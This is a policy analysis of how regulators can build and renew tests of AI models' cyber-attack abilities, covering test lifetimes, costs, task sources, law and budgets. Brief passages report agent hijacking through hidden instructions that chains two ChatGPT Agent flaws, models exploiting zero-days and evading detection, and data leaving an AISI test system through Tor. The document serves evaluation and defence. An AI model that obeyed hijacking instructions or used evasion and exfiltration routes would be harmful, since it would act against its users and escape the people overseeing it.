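A regulator can estimate how difficult a new test must be from the growth of models' time horizons. Suppose the horizon doubles every D months, the test takes b months to build, and it must then last u months. By the end of that period, the horizon will have doubled (b + u)/D times, so the hardest tasks must be at least this long:

required length = 2^((b + u)/D) × today's time horizon

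For a test that takes five months to build and must last a year, the multiple is 2^(17/4), or about 19, if the horizon doubles every four months, and 2^(17/8), or about 4.4, if it doubles every eight. AISI's estimates of the doubling time have moved from eight months towards four.

The table shows how the multiple changes with the regulator's plans. The last row allows for a model that arrives seven months ahead of the trend, as Mythos Preview did on Epoch AI's cyber index.

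| Plan | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months to build, 12 months of use | 19 | 4.4 |
| 1 month to build, 12 months of use | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| 5 months to build, 3 months of use | 4 | 2 |
| 5 months to build, 12 months of use, 7-month jump | 64 | 8 |

The formula also gives how long a planned test will last. If its hardest tasks are h times as long as today's horizon, the test will remain useful for D × log₂(h) − b months after it is finished. With tasks four times as long and a five-month build, it would last 11 months at the slower rate and 3 months at the faster one. With tasks only twice as long, it would be out of date a month before it was finished at the faster rate.

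Keeping a test useful for a year is an ambitious target. Epoch AI released Tier 4 of FrontierMath in July 2025. About 14 months later, in September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on it. Astra also came close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-3, released in March, within six months of the test's release, but only with a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features.

Tests that are replaced sooner can use easier tasks but need more builders. If a range takes five months to build and lasts three, a regulator needs two teams building in parallel to avoid gaps. If it lasts a year, one team has seven months between projects to maintain the range, check it for errors or work on tests for another danger.

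The calculation treats a task's length as a measure of its difficulty, which is only roughly true. On Irregular's tests of how well models evade detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although Astra was far ahead on most of Irregular's other tests. Zero Energy did not measure evasion because nobody was watching the network. Models might therefore take longer to outgrow a range with a real security team than one with twice as many steps. But such a range would be expensive to run, since the defenders would have to take part in every attempt unless software could replace them.

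### The cost of human comparison times

To use time horizons, testers have to know how long their tasks take skilled people. AISI estimates that the best models have a cyber time horizon of about 14 hours, with a budget of 50 million tokens per task. Tasks 19 times as long would take an expert 266 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, and tasks 4.4 times as long would take about one and a half working weeks.

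If a regulator wanted 20 such tasks, had three experts complete each one, and paid them $150 an hour, the longer tasks would cost about $2.4 million and the shorter ones about $550,000. The hourly rate and the number of experts are assumptions, and the true cost would be higher because some experts would give up or fail.

Timing people also delays the test. If it adds two months to the build, the multiple at the faster doubling rate rises from 19 to 27. The regulator then needs longer tasks, which take longer to time. At that doubling rate, each month of delay raises the required length by about 19%.

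Competitions provide human results more cheaply for short tasks. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, held a contest between AI and human teams in April 2025. The AI teams did about as well as the 403 human teams on the easy challenges, solving 19 of 20, but much worse on the final multi-step ones, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025). But a regulator that used a contest would reveal its tasks to hundreds of people, and few people would compete for seven weeks.

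Testers could instead time people on each stage of an attack and add up the times. This would probably underestimate the total, because someone who receives the stages one at a time doesn't have to work out how to get from one to the next. AISI and METR already rely on experts' estimates for many of their longest tasks.

A regulator needs to know how long tasks take people mainly to track a trend. It can often judge whether a model has crossed a threshold without those times, by choosing a target that resembles the systems it wants to protect. The NCSC warned organisations without needing to know how long Zero Energy would take a person. Haigh compared the result with the security practices his agency commonly sees, and concluded that the newest models could, and perhaps likely would, be able to compromise some British company networks on their own.

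### Tasks that experts build

Experts can design a task around a particular route to harm, and nobody outside the project sees it before the first test. But large cyber ranges take months to build, and smaller tasks soon become too easy. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of Irregular's 22 short challenges at least once. Its average success rate on Irregular's ten longer attack scenarios was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the longer scenarios could still measure some further improvement.

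Experts also make mistakes. AISI's review missed the router error, and FrontierMath's builders had to correct many of its problems. Every month spent checking a test leaves less time to use it before models outgrow it, but a regulator that skips the checks may not know what the results mean.

### Unsolved problems and current software

A tester can avoid writing an answer key by choosing problems that nobody has solved. No answer can leak before a model finds one. Mathematics has many such problems, including hundreds posed by Paul Erdős. However, experts can take a long time to check a proposed proof unless the model writes it in a form that software can verify.

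Nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is either, since the best mathematicians may have tried and failed to solve it, or may never have seriously tried. Once a model's solution becomes public, the problem can't fairly test the next model. A model's results on unsolved maths problems also show little about whether it can help someone attack a network or make a weapon.

Cyber tests match the danger more closely when they use current software. Irregular's FrontierCyber has 226 challenges based on off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each has a goal that testers can verify, with no planted flaw and no set route. Some challenges require the model to find a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw that the product's maker doesn't yet know about. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

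| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular grouped the challenges by how hard it expected them to be. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones, so the easy, medium and hard labels are a poor guide to how well these models performed. Neither model solved an elite challenge, perhaps because these are far harder or because some have no solution.

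Software makers keep fixing flaws, so the targets become harder without any work by the regulator. But to compare models, the regulator has to keep a fixed copy of each target, as Irregular did for Astra and Sol. A copy that lacks later fixes gradually becomes a test of known flaws, descriptions of which may have been in newer models' training data.

A model's success in attacking real software can be dangerous in itself. Astra found and exploited a flaw in a widely used database system that would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the developer may hold a working attack that nobody else knows about. The regulator has to report the flaw to the software's maker and keep the details secret until users can install a fix, as Irregular is doing.

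These tests can also justify their cost by finding security flaws. AISI describes a frontier model that found a way for an ordinary user of a real system to reach other users' data. The attack combined five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The model found it for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. A regulator could arrange such tests with the owners of important systems, who would learn about weaknesses in them even if the results were useless for comparing models.

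### Newly published material

As a compromise, testers can use recently disclosed software flaws, which have known answers that older models can't have trained on. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. According to the software company Anaconda, Astra succeeded about 39% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol about 11% on a version built from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026.

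The new version made the test useful again, but it doesn't show how much contamination had raised the earlier score. The new flaws may have been harder to exploit, and Astra scored its 39% under a limit of about 75,000 output tokens. Fresh material also helps only temporarily, because developers will include the new flaws in later training data.

Uncheatable Eval, an open project, applies the same idea to ordinary text by measuring how well a language model predicts recently published articles, code and other writing. The tasks cost almost nothing and need no answer key, because the correct next word is already in the text. But good prediction doesn't show whether a model can take over a network, and the method needs the model's word probabilities, which many companies don't reveal. It is better suited to quickly checking the general ability of models with public weights than to judging how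 dangerous a model is.

### Generated variants and tasks written by AI

Software can also turn one task into many by changing the names, addresses, passwords and layout of a simulated network. Memorising one version would then help a developer less on the next. Researchers in cybersecurity training were working on ways to generate these simulated networks, called ranges, automatically well before current models existed. *RangeFactory* (2026) extends this approach to ranges in which an attacker has to pass through several machines.

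Variants protect against leaks but not against saturation, because a model that can solve the original can usually solve the variants too. A generator could make the attack longer by joining several networks together. If a model has a 98% chance of success at each step, going from 32 steps to 64 would cut its completion rate from about 52% to 27%. But this would mostly test whether the model can avoid mistakes for longer, and wouldn't show whether it can do the kind of original research that solved Zero Energy.

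A language model can write more varied tasks, but it may miss the same things as the model under test. If neither model can generate a certain kind of attack, the suite will omit it, and the tested model will appear to have covered everything. An AI checker trained on similar data might not detect the omission. A model might also score unusually well on tasks written in its own style. Testers can look for this by having models from different companies write tasks and checking whether each model does better on the tasks it wrote.

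A model can sometimes write a problem that a stronger model can't solve, because hiding a flaw in a program is often easier than finding it. A regulator could therefore keep its tasks secret by writing them with a model that has public weights and runs on the regulator's own computers. Haigh, citing AISI, puts such models 4 to 6 months behind the best commercial ones. Human experts would still have to check that each task is solvable and relevant to a real danger.

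The table compares the sources. Its ratings are judgements, because nobody has built equivalent tests by each method and compared their costs and lifetimes.

| Source of tasks | Cost | Time needed | Secrecy | Relevance to dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-built ranges | High | Months | Strong until first use | High |
| Unsolved maths problems | Low to find, high to check | Days or weeks | No answer to leak | Low |
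| Current software | Moderate | Weeks | Public targets, no known answers | High for cyber |
| Newly disclosed flaws | Low to moderate | Days or weeks | Lasts until models train on them | Fairly high for cyber |
| Newly published text | Very low | Days | Lasts until models train on it | Low |
| Generated variants | Low after the first | Hours or days | Good if the generator stays secret | Same as the original |
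| AI-written tasks | Low, plus human checks | Days or weeks | Depends on where the writer runs | Uncertain |

A regulator could use expert-built cyber ranges and current software to judge whether models have crossed a threshold. It could replace tasks that may have leaked with generated variants, and newly disclosed flaws can serve as tests while experts build the next range. Regulators have fewer options in biology, because it has no equivalent of testing a model on off-the-shelf software, and experts have to establish that each safe proxy is relevant.

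### A cycle of renewal

A regulator that waits until a model solves its hardest test will start building the replacement too late. If a new test takes five months to build and the best model's horizon doubles every four months, the regulator has to start while its hardest tasks are still about 2.4 times (2^(5/4)) as long as that horizon. If the horizon doubles every eight months, it can wait until they are about 1.5 times as long. It should recalculate this ratio whenever its estimate of the doubling time changes.

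Partial credit can give an earlier warning that models are outgrowing a test, as it did on The Last Ones. A regulator could start building a new range when any model gets halfway through the current one, or immediately if a model solves it even once. These rules can produce false alarms, but a false alarm only means that the new range is ready early.

The regulator also needs a reserve of finished tasks that it has never sent to a developer. If its current tests leak, it can switch to the reserve instead of stopping its tests for months. But the reserve becomes less useful as models improve. If the best model's horizon doubles every four months, a task eight times as long as that horizon today will only match it in a year. The regulator should therefore use the oldest reserve tasks first and add new ones regularly, rather than build one large store.

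A regulator can check its reserve tasks without exposing them by running models with public weights on its own computers. If one of these models solves a task, the best commercial models almost certainly can too. The same runs could also reveal errors like the one in Zero Energy's router settings before the official test, although a weaker model might not find them.

A task that no longer separates the best models can still be used to track models with public weights. Haigh expects these to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, and testing them on Zero Energy could show when they do. The timing matters because anyone can remove the safeguards from such a model and no company can withdraw it. The regulator should therefore keep a range secret until these models have caught up, then publish it if it contains no attacks that still work. Outsiders could then look for faults in it and check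 old results.

### What incidents can add

Incidents can reveal dangers that a suite leaves out. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving one of its testing systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had given the models internet access, because a capable attacker would have it, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. It ran Zero Energy without internet access, which is safer. But an attacker's model could look up information and download tools, which is another reason to treat the Zero Energy results as a minimum.

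Regulators can also find new tasks by working with companies. In 2025 CAISI's testers found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a person's behalf. They first thought both were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with agent hijacking, which uses hidden instructions to make an AI system act against its user. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says it could have let someone control the computer systems the agent was using. A suite that tested software flaws and hijacking separately would have missed this attack.

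Attacks on real organisations are harder to turn into tests. The Straits Times reports that AI-assisted attacks recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Investigators could rebuild the attacked networks as ranges, but victims may not want to share the details, and investigators may not know how much the AI contributed. Reported attacks also show only what criminals have already tried, so tests built from them alone would always be behind.

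The list of dangers also needs regular review. AISI says its list may change as it learns more about how serious and common new risks are. A regulator could review every serious incident within a fixed period and record whether an existing test would have detected the ability involved. If several incidents in a row involve abilities the suite doesn't test, the regulator should add a new area before making existing tests harder.

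### What the law requires

The EU has the strongest legal powers. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the provider's documents are not enough to check compliance, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. The office can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026.

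Under Article 92, the office "may" conduct evaluations, so it has the power to test models but no duty to maintain a test suite. The duty to keep tests current falls on companies, because Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, also asks for evaluations that are at least state of the art.

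This wording stays current without amendments to the law, because a saturated test eventually stops being state of the art. But someone has to decide when that has happened. A company could argue that a test still counts because others use it, and formal standards usually take years to write. The AI Office could settle such disputes more easily if it regularly published a list of tests it no longer accepts as evidence of safety. It would also need staff who could build and run better tests.

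American policy focuses more on creating tests than on replacing them. The June 2026 order allowed 60 days for its classified benchmark, less than half the time AISI spent on Zero Energy. The agencies may have had existing material to work with, but 60 days is very little time to build and check a hard new range. A deadline for the first version also doesn't keep the test current. Congress could require the agencies to report annually on when they last replaced their hardest tasks and whether any model had solved them.

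In Britain, access to models has depended on agreements with companies. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the government would make these agreements mandatory, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. Seven months later, OpenAI still described its agreements with AISI and CAISI as voluntary. AISI can build any test without a law, but it needs the companies' cooperation to run tests on unreleased models with the safeguards off.

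### What the budgets allow

Running a hard test is cheap compared with building it. If GPT-6.2 Astra's runs cost $168 each on average, all 12 cost about $2,000. If ten specialists each cost $200,000 a year, a five-month build would cost about $830,000 in staff time, and a regulator that needed four new ranges a year would spend about $3.3 million. Timing people on one set of 20 long tasks, for comparison with the models, would bring the total to about $5.7 million.

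A programme like this for cybersecurity alone would use more than half of CAISI's $10 million annual budget. AISI's budget is about eight times as large and could support similar work in several areas. These estimates depend on assumed salaries and team sizes, but they suggest CAISI could not renew hard tests in every area unless other agencies shared the work.

Governments could also share the work. In May 2026, AISI announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to work together on evaluation methods and share research findings. If two institutes each built a range every six months and exchanged them, both would have a new one every three months at half the cost of building them all alone. They would have to trust each other with the tasks, because a leak at either institute would expose both countries' tests.
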